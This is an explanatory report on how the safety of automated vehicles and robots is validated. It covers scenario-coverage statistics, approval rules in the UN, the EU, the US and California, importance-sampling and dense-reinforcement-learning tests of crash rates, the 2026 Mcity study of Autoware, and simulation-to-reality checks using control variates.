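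If engineers have recorded 10,000 interactions and seen 40 types only once, the estimated chance that the next interaction will be of a new type is 0.4 percent. The standard error of this estimate is approximately √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, N₂ is the number seen exactly twice, and n is the number of interactions. With 20 types seen twice, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points and the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.55 percent.

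With an unseen share of 0.4 percent and one interaction per mile, the car will meet an unlisted type every 250 miles on average. If more than about one in 370,000 of those encounters killed someone, they alone would push the car's death rate above the 2013 human rate. To rule this out without any assumption about how the car copes with unfamiliar situations, engineers would have to show that new types appear less than 1.09 times in 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, that takes 275 million miles without a new type, the same distance as RAND's figure. Scenario testing can require fewer miles only if there is some reason to believe that the car usually copes with unlisted types.

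The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort interactions. If they count all cut-ins as one type, new types soon become rare, but if they also separate interactions by rain, darkness and the color of the other car, almost every interaction is a new type. The estimate holds only for the places and conditions in which they collected the data, so they must recheck a list that seems complete in Phoenix before relying on it for winter driving in Boston.

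The Cruise crash shows that a list of scenarios can include every component of a situation but not the situation itself. Colliding with a pedestrian and pulling over after a side impact are both obvious scenarios, but Cruise's software failed when it misclassified the first as the second. The European Commission's 2022 regulation already covered the moments after a crash. Under it, an automated vehicle must try to stop and reach a safe state, and may not resume normal operation until its self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that it is safe. A car might therefore comply even if its self-checks misclassified the crash.

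### Tuning to the list

If developers know the test cases, they can adjust the software until the car passes them all. Each adjustment may be a real improvement, but the score becomes weaker evidence of how the car will perform in other situations. The risk is greater for trained software, because developers can add the test cases to its training data. The car might then respond perfectly when another vehicle cuts in 15 meters ahead, but do worse at 17 meters.

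Testers can limit this by keeping some cases secret or by choosing new speeds and gaps at random once the software is final. The protection weakens with use because a developer who fails learns something about the hidden cases before trying again. Concentrating on rare and extreme situations can also divert attention from ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite research that found no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior before more than 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes.

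### What approval rules ask for

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is meant for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

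According to UN News (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show that their test tools are credible and to have an audited safety management system, which is a documented way of finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. They also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the evidence was expected to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report serious safety events.

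The rules set no maximum failure rate. The draft relied on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore choose methods that suit their system, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from similar evidence. Officials have been drafting guidance to make interpretation more uniform and expected to revise it at a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international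 motoring federation (FIA), calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

The European Union's own 2022 regulation is more specific. It includes the cut-in formula and requires a car traveling at up to 60 kilometers per hour to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometers per hour. Manufacturers must add scenarios for other foreseeable hazards. The approval authority examines the documents, makes spot checks and tests selected functions on a track and in traffic. Simulation may supplement the prescribed physical tests but not replace them.

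The regulation requires manufacturers to show both that the system does not increase risk overall compared with manually driven vehicles and that it does not do so in any safety-relevant scenario. A fleet that saved many lives but was worse than people at avoiding cyclists would therefore fail. Road testing could hardly prove the second requirement. If a scenario accounted for one-twentieth of deaths from human driving, a fleet would need to drive 5.5 billion miles without a death of that kind to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers in that scenario.

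The EU regulation also suggests, in a footnote, that manufacturers could consider a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European crash data. At RAND's assumed 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate. Showing at 95 percent confidence that cars meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. But the footnote calls the figure indicative and allows other metrics, so manufacturers do not have to meet it.

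For most uses, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometers per hour. The approval authority sets the pass marks for a list of parking scenarios and may ask for additional scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a system to the tests. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest person the system can detect, and the authority uses an object of that size in the obstacle tests. How well the tests protect small children therefore depends on whether the authority challenges the manufacturer's choice.

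Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it gives no failure rate. The UN rules use a similar standard, under which a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

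This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but it is hard to express as a crash rate without knowing how many miles careful people drive. It is much easier to apply to a single scenario, where an evaluator can calculate whether an alert driver with normal reactions would have had room to stop. A careful-driver rule therefore tends to lead regulators to use scenario tests rather than the mileage comparisons in Waymo's record.

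The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no general test of how well software drives. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including automated ones. NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from after release, when operators must report crashes, and has asked to extend that reporting for three years in a streamlined form (NHTSA, 2026).

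The global regulation could change this, but UN adoption does not make it American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that have signed the relevant agreement are expected to begin the process of incorporating all or part of the regulation, and a country that decides it cannot gives written notice with its reasons.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies have to describe the operational design domain and certify that they have tested the vehicles under those conditions, but do not have to prove a particular crash or death rate. The department can also withdraw a permit, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the October 2023 crash.

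## Simulation that makes rare crashes common

Lists of scenarios can expose faults, but passing them does not give a crash rate. Simulated traffic can give one if the test car meets each situation as often as it would on real roads, because testers then only have to count crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that estimating the probability of a crash is also more realistic than proving that the car always drives correctly, since nobody can fully define "correctly". For example, whether a car is right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it depends on how much danger this causes to others. The paper's method is to record the shortest time to collision in each simulated run and estimate how often it falls below a safety threshold in ordinary traffic.

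Simulated miles are cheap and hurt nobody, but testers need as many of them as real miles to estimate a crash rate equally precisely. If a car crashes once in a million runs, estimating that rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 96 crashes, as it would on the road, and so about 96 million runs. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles over the years. RAND's test of a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11.3 billion of those miles, and a change to the software might mean starting again.

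### Weighting each crash

Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous runs common and then correcting for it. Let *x* stand for everything that other drivers do in a run, P(x) for how likely that is in ordinary traffic, and P(A|x) for the chance that the test car crashes when it happens. The crash rate is

P(A) = Σ P(A|x) × P(x)

Testers can choose different probabilities, q(x), that favor dangerous runs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

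P(A) = Σ [P(A|x) × P(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of the bracketed term over runs drawn with the new probabilities. Testers therefore draw runs from q, weight each crash by P(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of the weights by the number of runs. As long as q(x) is above zero for every run in which a crash is possible, the result is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true crash rate.

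Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in 1 run out of 10,000, and the test car then crashes 1 time in 100. Sharp cut-ins therefore cause one crash per million runs. If testers simulate only runs with a sharp cut-in, each of those runs turns up 10,000 times too often, so each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. Estimating a 1 percent chance to within 20 percent takes

(1.96 / 0.20)² × (1 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 9,500 runs

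About 95 of these runs end in a crash. After weighting, they count as 0.0095 crashes, and dividing by the 9,500 runs gives a rate of one crash per million runs. The testers get the right answer after 9,500 runs instead of 96 million.

Suppose the car also fails to stop for vehicles backing out of driveways, and this causes one more crash per million runs, so the true rate is two per million. Testers who don't know about the driveways simulate only cut-ins, see about 95 crashes as before, and report a rate of 1.0 per million with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Their estimate is half the true rate, and nothing in their data looks wrong. Running a hundred times as many simulations would narrow the interval to between 0.98 and 1.02 but wouldn't bring it closer to two.

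The testers broke the condition because their q gave driveway runs no chance of appearing. The usual remedy, defensive importance sampling, is to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. If they add 9,500 ordinary runs to the 9,500 cut-ins, the estimate is unbiased again. But only about 1 percent of such tests would include a driveway crash. In the rest, the estimate stays near 1 per million. When a driveway crash does occur, its weight is 2 instead of about 1/5,000, and the estimate jumps to about 106 per million. The average over all such tests is two per million, though hardly any single test comes close to it. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one driveway crash, the testers would need about 3 million ordinary runs.

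### Changing one car at a time

A run through real traffic contains hundreds of separate decisions by other drivers, and altering all of them makes the estimate unreliable. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios of true to sampled probability for each altered decision. When many ratios are multiplied, most weights become tiny and a few become enormous, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs.

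Feng and colleagues cite a lower limit of e^D − 1 on the variance of a single run's result, relative to the square of the crash rate. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the testers' probabilities are from the ideal ones, which would give the exact crash rate with no random error. Testers therefore need at least 96 × (e^D − 1) runs to reach the 20 percent margin. D grows in proportion to the number of altered decisions. If each adds 0.1, the minimum is 165 runs for 10 decisions, 2.1 million for 100 and 115 million for 140. At 140 decisions, importance sampling needs more runs than plain simulation for a car that crashes once in a million runs.

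Their solution was to alter very few decisions. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles, which together accounted for 91.5 percent of US road deaths in 2018. The method works as follows:

1. Build ordinary traffic from recorded driving. They used 186 million data points from Michigan highways in dry daylight, including about 14,000 lane changes. Every second, each simulated car either changes lanes or picks one of 31 accelerations, as often as real drivers did in the same position.
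2. For each action that a nearby car might take, multiply its natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car. This product is the action's criticality.
3. Pick the car with the highest total criticality. If no car poses a danger, leave the traffic alone.
4. Draw that car's action partly from ordinary behavior and partly from the dangerous actions, in proportion to their criticality. All other cars behave naturally.
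5. Record the ratio of true to sampled probability for each altered action, and weight the run by the product.

The researchers tested two simulated driving systems over runs of 400 meters (a quarter mile). One followed fixed formulas for following cars and changing lanes, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. The method altered 1.7 percent of nearby cars' actions in tests of the rule-based system and 1.5 percent in tests of the trained system. The trained system crashed in 4.6 percent of the altered runs, but its weighted crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles. The rule-based system's rate was one per 513,000 miles, close to the one per 479,000 for American highway drivers. For the trained system, reaching the required precision took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores with plain simulation and less than 20 seconds with altered traffic.

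Step 2 uses a surrogate model because the chance of a crash depends on how the test car would react, and the testers treat that car as a black box. The surrogate here is a set of formulas for ordinary human driving. If it avoids a crash that the real system would have, the method sets the situation's criticality too low and does not make it more common, as in the driveway example. The natural share of the traffic keeps the estimate unbiased in theory, but testers may have to wait as long as in plain simulation for the crash to appear. In this study the surrogate used the same kind of formulas as the rule-based system, yet the speed-up was larger for the trained system, so a moderately wrong surrogate does not always slow the test.

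### Training a network to choose the danger

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced part of this hand-made procedure with a neural network. At each dangerous moment, the network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes its hostile move. It learns by reinforcement, adjusting its choices based on a score after each run. A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash loses points in proportion to its weight multiplied by a second weight that reflects how the training data were collected.

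The penalty is largest for heavily weighted crashes, which are too rare in the altered traffic compared with how often they happen naturally. These crashes make an estimate unstable, as the driveway crash did when it pushed the estimate to 106 per million. To reduce the penalty, the network has to make them more common in the altered traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because little of the training data involves danger. The researchers discarded every moment that posed no danger, joined the remaining moments together and trained only on them, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. They compared the two methods on a simpler task, in which a network steered the eight nearest cars to make the test car crash as often as possible. The dense method discarded 80.5 percent of whole runs and 99.3 percent of all time steps. The network trained this way learned to cause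 more crashes, while the one trained the ordinary way did not improve.

They also found that training could go wrong when the network learned from traffic it was controlling. The crash rate during training rose sharply, which looked like success, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate. The network probably kept returning to the kinds of crash it had already learned to cause and neglected the others. The researchers avoided this by collecting all the training data with one fixed policy.

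The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30 percent, a looser standard than the 20 percent used above. Meeting it with plain simulation takes about 30 crashes at 90 percent confidence.

| Test | Plain simulation | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, rule-based system | 44 million runs | 87,000 | 500 times |
| 2021, highway, trained system | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 times |
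| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| 2023, highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| 2023, urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the track tests, the researchers ran a real Lincoln fitted with the Autoware driving software on an empty track, while a computer added virtual cars to what the software perceived. The simulations of the urban track, Mcity at the University of Michigan, were based on real traffic data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, a notice from CCAT, a federally funded research center that supported the work.

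The best evidence that the method is unbiased comes from the two-lane highway, where the researchers also ran the plain simulation. The car crashed about 37 times in 234 million plain runs and about 10,000 times in 3.15 million altered runs. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, and so did the rates for each type of crash, within the precision of the test. But 37 crashes allow only a coarse check. A fault that caused 5 percent of the crashes would have had about a 16 percent chance of causing no crashes in the plain simulation.

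The check also becomes impractical where the method is most useful. The table's figures of 21 million and 25 million ordinary track tests are calculations from the estimated crash rate, not counts of tests anyone drove. The largest speed-ups therefore depend on theory, and on the assumption that the altered traffic leaves out no important kind of crash.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) named the underlying problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, a preprint followed by a journal article in 2024. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them, and the amount of data needed grows sharply as the events become rarer. Liu and Feng distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality," in which the number of possible situations multiplies with each quantity needed to describe them. For example, a grid with ten values for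 each of six quantities has a million points, and one with twelve quantities has a trillion.

Driving involves both rare events and many variables, and Liu and Feng argue that each problem makes the standard remedy for the other work poorly. Importance sampling handles rare events but breaks down when there are many variables, so most tests of this kind cover only a few seconds and a few cars. Deep learning handles many variables but learns poorly when informative examples are one in a million.

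They also prove how much the useless data hurt. A network learns from an average of many small corrections, one from each piece of data. Let X be one such correction, μ its average, and ρ the share of the data that comes from dangerous moments. Corrections from ordinary driving average out to zero, so leaving them out does not change μ. It does change the variance:

- using all the data, the variance is E[X²] − μ²
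- using only the dangerous moments, it is ρ × E[X²] − μ²

An average computed from only the dangerous moments has at most ρ times the variance of one computed from all the data, where ρ is the fraction of moments that are dangerous. If one moment in a million is dangerous, dropping the rest cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million.

The proof assumes that corrections are about as large in dangerous moments as in ordinary ones. Liu and Feng consider this reasonable early in training, when the network's settings are still random. The assumption may fail later in training, and then the theorem guarantees only that discarding ordinary data does no harm.

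The larger difficulty is deciding which moments are dangerous. Liu and Feng warn that the network has to learn from near-misses as well as crashes. The training data should also leave out the early part of a crash, before anyone did anything hazardous. A measure of danger that overlooks some kind of crash would discard the data that could reveal it. In 2023, Feng and colleagues tried to guard against this with a measure meant to overestimate the chance of a crash within about a second, though it could still miss unfamiliar kinds of failure.

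### The two-part assessment of 2026

Liu and colleagues proposed an independent testing program for automated vehicles that combines scenario tests with importance sampling. In the scenario tests, called the Behavioral Competency Test, Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 skills. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling.

Autoware.Universe is the latest version of the software used in the 2023 track tests. Liu and colleagues chose it because it is open to researchers, and note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They tested it for city driving in daylight and fair weather, on roads with a 30-mile-per-hour limit. In simulation, they gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so the results don't measure how well it perceives its surroundings.

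The competency test had 783 cases and 2,349 runs in all, and a single collision was enough to fail a skill. Autoware failed these eight:

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
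| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The detailed records help explain some of the failures. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, the car had to swerve, but in 153 runs it never moved sideways by more than 3.4 centimeters. The records also show problems in tests that Autoware passed. It passed the test in which a car drifts over from the next lane, but in 31 of 108 runs its front end had drawn level with the other car by the time the danger was over. It also followed other cars without colliding, but its typical gap was 8.5 seconds, about four times what Liu and colleagues consider the upper limit of normal.

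The Driving Intelligence Test used a simulated copy of Mcity, with an urban main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Ordinary traffic models contain too few crashes, so Liu and colleagues built human error into theirs. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjusted the frequency of each kind of error, over several rounds, until the mix of crashes resembled police records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because they tuned the model to crash statistics.

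Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in this traffic, where the method of 2021 and 2023 made hostile moves more frequent. The simulation took 936 hours of computing on several servers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 330 miles. The human rate in the records is about a thousand times lower, at one crash every 333,000 miles.

A system that crashes this often is easy to evaluate. Even plain simulation would have needed only about 32,000 miles to estimate its crash rate to within 20 percent, compared with 32 million for a car as safe as the human drivers. The study therefore shows that the procedure can identify a poor system, but does not test it on the very safe systems that importance sampling is meant for.

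Continuous traffic also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a new route around an entering car that had edged into its path at a particular angle. This happened only when the cars were in certain relative positions, and the developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light because it predicted, without accounting for traffic signals, that a car facing a red light would drive through.

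Liu and colleagues describe the hostile car's behavior as a weighted average of natural and dangerous actions, but the formula they print leaves out the natural part and sets the weight to 3,000, when it should be at most 1. This may be only a notation error. If the natural part really were missing, though, the hostile car could never make a move that is harmless according to the surrogate, and the condition for an unbiased estimate would fail.

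The physical tests were much smaller. On the Mcity track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software was tested on two of the 14 skills, responding to a left-turning vehicle and to a child crossing the road. The dummy car and dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could safely drive over. The Tesla faced five cases for each skill and passed all ten. Even if those cases were a random sample of such situations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Liu and colleagues present these runs to show that outsiders can test a commercial car, not to judge its safety. A Lincoln with Autoware also drove several laps among virtual cars and had crashes like those in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues report no crash rate for it.

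### A crash rate inside the simulator

A weighted crash rate applies to the traffic from which the testers took the true probabilities P(x). In the 2026 study, those probabilities describe simulated drivers on a simulated track in fair weather, and the test car has everyone's exact position. Importance sampling cannot show whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

The two studies of Autoware at Mcity show how much the crash rate can depend on the setting. In 2023, Feng and colleagues calculated that ordinary testing on that track would take 21 million tests, which implies roughly 1.4 crashes per million tests. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found 3 crashes per thousand miles. These rates would match only if each 2023 test covered about two and a half feet. Both the software and the model of human error changed between the studies, so each figure may be correct for its own version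 of the car and simulated traffic.

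## The gap between simulation and reality

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs in the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes two errors it can cause. A simulator that is more forgiving than the real world hides failures, which gives testers false confidence and can put an unsafe machine on the street. A simulator can also produce failures that never occur on the road, and these false alarms waste engineers' time. Importance sampling does not correct either error.

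### Where a simulator can be wrong

A simulator has to imitate what the machine's sensors pick up, how objects move and touch, what other people do, and how often each situation arises. These hypothetical errors illustrate each part:

| Part of the gap | Driving | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Simulated lane markings are crisp, but low sun on a wet road hides the real ones | The simulated mug is matte, but the real one reflects the lamp above it |
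| Physics and contact | Simulated tires grip a wet road better than real ones | Simulated fingers hold a cup that would slip out of real ones |
| Behavior of other people | Simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across | None, if the hand works alone |
| Frequencies of situations | Simulated traffic has a cut-in every 10 miles, real traffic every 5 miles | The test objects are mostly dry boxes, but a real kitchen is full of wet plates |

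In their work at Mcity, Liu and colleagues name sensor images and human behavior as the main sources of the gap. For robot arms, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point to lighting, surface textures, friction and contact in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Contact matters more for a robot hand than for a car, which touches little besides the road, and a small error in friction can determine whether the hand drops a cup.

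Researchers have studied some parts of this gap much more than others. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 50 studies that try to make simulated traffic realistic, but only 12 that do so for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compares how people respond to an automated vehicle in a real place and in a full-scale virtual copy of that place. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to measure this difference.

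Wrong frequencies are easy to overlook because every simulated event can look right even when the number of events is wrong. A car that crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins would have 10 such crashes per million miles in the table's simulated traffic and 20 in the real traffic.

### Checking a simulator against real events

Engineers can rebuild a recorded drive from the car's sensor data, run the same software through it in simulation, and compare its steering and braking with what the car actually did. The replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car departs from the recording. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the driver behind should react, but a plain replay still moves that driver along the recorded path.

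In *Sim2Val*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Harvard University, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of driving scenes to compare two kinds of simulation. In one, other road users follow fixed paths. In the other, which needs more computation, they react. In scenes near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79 for how far the car strayed from its reference path. (A correlation of 0 means that one set of results does not help to predict the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) At intersections, the correlation was only 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision. This is only a hint that agreement weakens in more dangerous situations, because the scenes differ as well as the measures.

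Another check is to run the same scenario on a track and in simulation, with the same speeds and gaps, and compare the outcomes. This tests the simulated brakes, tires and sensors, but only in situations that are safe to stage. Putting a real car among virtual vehicles, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware, can reveal errors in how the simulator models the car, but not in how it models people. Their laps did not check the simulated sensors either, because the software received the other cars' exact positions both on the track and in simulation.

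Engineers compare the distributions of speeds, gaps and crash types in simulated and recorded traffic, which avoids having to match events one by one. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues could do this for their simulated drivers' crashes, but they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waits at traffic lights. They also had no real crash rate for Autoware, the system under test, so they did not check its simulated performance.

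Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94 percent of the 235 studies report some measurement or validation, but only 61 combine different types of measure, such as sensor accuracy, driving behavior, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. They add that even combining several measures does not establish that a simulated test and a physical one would produce the same verdict.

### Why rare events escape these checks

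Suppose a simulator and a test track agree on the outcome of all 1,000 paired tests. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on how often they would disagree is 0.3 percent. An error that small matters little for a robot that drops one cup in ten. But if the simulator gives a rate of one serious injury per 100,000 tasks, disagreements too rare to show up in the 1,000 tests could make the true rate about 300 times higher.

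Directly checking a simulator's estimate of a rare event rate requires the real-world data that the simulator was meant to replace. If a simulator gives a death rate of 0.5 per 100 million miles, confirming it to within 20 percent requires observing 96 deaths, which would take about 19 billion miles of real driving at that rate.

A simulator can be trustworthy in conditions where it has not been checked against reality if known laws connect common cases to rare ones. For example, engineers can estimate a car's stopping distance from 70 miles per hour fairly closely using friction and brake force measured at lower speeds. There is no comparable law for how a trained network will react to an image unlike any in its training data, or for what a frightened pedestrian will do.

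### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

For common outcomes, testers do not need a perfect simulator, because a small number of real trials can correct its bias. The method, called prediction-powered inference, has four steps:

1. Draw some situations at random from those the machine will meet in use, and run it in each one both in reality and in simulation.
2. Subtract the simulated result from the real result in each pair. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
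3. Run the simulator alone on many more situations drawn from the same mixture, and average the results.
4. Add the average difference to the average from the simulator.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials, in 90 of the 100 matching simulations, and in 88 percent of 10,000 further simulations. Its success rate is 10 percentage points lower in the real trials than in the matching simulations, so the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 88 − 10 = 78 percent.

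The precision of that estimate depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree. If they disagreed in only 10 trials, with the simulated arm succeeding and the real one failing each time, the 95 percent margin is ±5.9 points. The 100 real trials alone would give ±7.8 points, and matching ±5.9 without the simulator would take about 176 real trials. But the same totals could arise if the simulated and real results were unrelated, with 18 trials in which only the simulated arm succeeded and 8 in which only the real one did. The margin would then be ±9.8 points, wider than from the real trials alone.

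Control variates, an older statistical technique, remove that risk by giving the simulator an adjustable weight β. If Y is a real result, S the simulated result paired with it and S′ a result from the simulator alone, the estimate from *n* pairs and *k* further simulations is

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Y − βS) + (β/k) Σ S′

Setting β to 1 gives the four steps above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Luo and colleagues show that with the best choice of β the variance of the estimate is

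(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. With a very large number of simulations, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and the number of real trials needed falls by the fraction ρ².

| Correlation between paired results | Real trials needed to match 100 without a simulator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

The fraction of real trials saved is the square of the correlation between simulated and real results, so a moderately good simulator saves little. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the real trials.

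### The savings measured so far

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on a real automated car, using a simulator that rebuilds logged scenes. They estimated the car's average distance from the nearest other vehicle from 138 intersection scenes that were both driven and simulated and 781 that were only simulated. The real and simulated results for the paired scenes had a correlation of 0.995, and the margin of error was as narrow as 807 real scenes would have given without the simulator. The simulator was so accurate on this measure that the number of simulations limited the reduction in real scenes needed. Such close agreement is less surprising when the simulation is built from a recording of the same drive, and average distance to other vehicles is a very different measure from a crash rate.

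The same technique barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. Over 200 paired trials, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3 percent. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report a gain equivalent to 38 percent more real tests, excluding the 50 pairs used for training. Overall, the variance fell by only about 6 percent, equivalent to roughly 13 more real trials.

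Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them in a set place. They tested two policies, which are trained programs that turn what a robot senses into movements. For the first, they drew 60 real objects at random from about 120 and averaged the scores from five real attempts with each. They paired each average with 100 simulated attempts on a digital copy of the object. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects cut the number of real trials needed by just over 25 percent. Under the formula above, the saving could be nearly half. Part of the shortfall probably comes from leaving β at 1 and from using intervals that are guaranteed to hold for small samples.

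For the second policy, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation saved just over 20 percent of the trials. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. The arm did well from the other positions, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. This is discouraging for safety testing, because a machine that is nearly ready for release also succeeds almost every time.

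These methods assume that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from a separate digital collection and removed those unlike anything in the real set. They acknowledge that their 120 objects only approximate the range a robot would meet. They also caution that intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few real trials, because testers have to estimate the random variation from those same trials.

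Real and simulated trials cannot always be paired, for example because nobody can place real blocks exactly where the simulated ones were. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a network on any related data to predict the real result, then use a few real trials to correct the network's bias. For a driving policy, they had 200 evaluations of the latest version and 1,000 of each of five earlier versions. Their method cut the variance by 38.4 percent, so the 200 evaluations gave an estimate as precise as about 325 would without it. However, this experiment used a detailed simulation in place of the real world.

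When harm is rare, the paired trials may include none by either the real machine or its simulated copy. The measured bias is then zero, and the calculation returns the simulator's own harm rate with a tiny margin of error. The trials still don't show how often the real machine does harm when the simulated one does not. Putting a limit on that rate takes at least as many real trials as a test without a simulator, however many simulations the testers add. *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both present their methods as ways to estimate averages and leave the risk of rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

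### Predicting how often a robot succeeds

Simulators do better at predicting ordinary success rates, which robot developers need to compare policies. Badithela and colleagues report that SIMPLER, a physics-based simulator adjusted to look and move like the real setup, ranked policies in the same order as real trials did. Other researchers avoid building every scene by hand by using a learned video model, often called a world model, which generates the images a robot's cameras would show after each action.

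Researchers usually judge a world model by how well its predicted success rates correlate with real ones across a set of policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats this correlation as the central measure. The reported correlations are high. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation was 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. In *PlayWorld* (2026), it was 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), which covers three policies on four tasks, the average rose from 0.602 to 0.885 after the developers also trained the model on the physical state of the scene.

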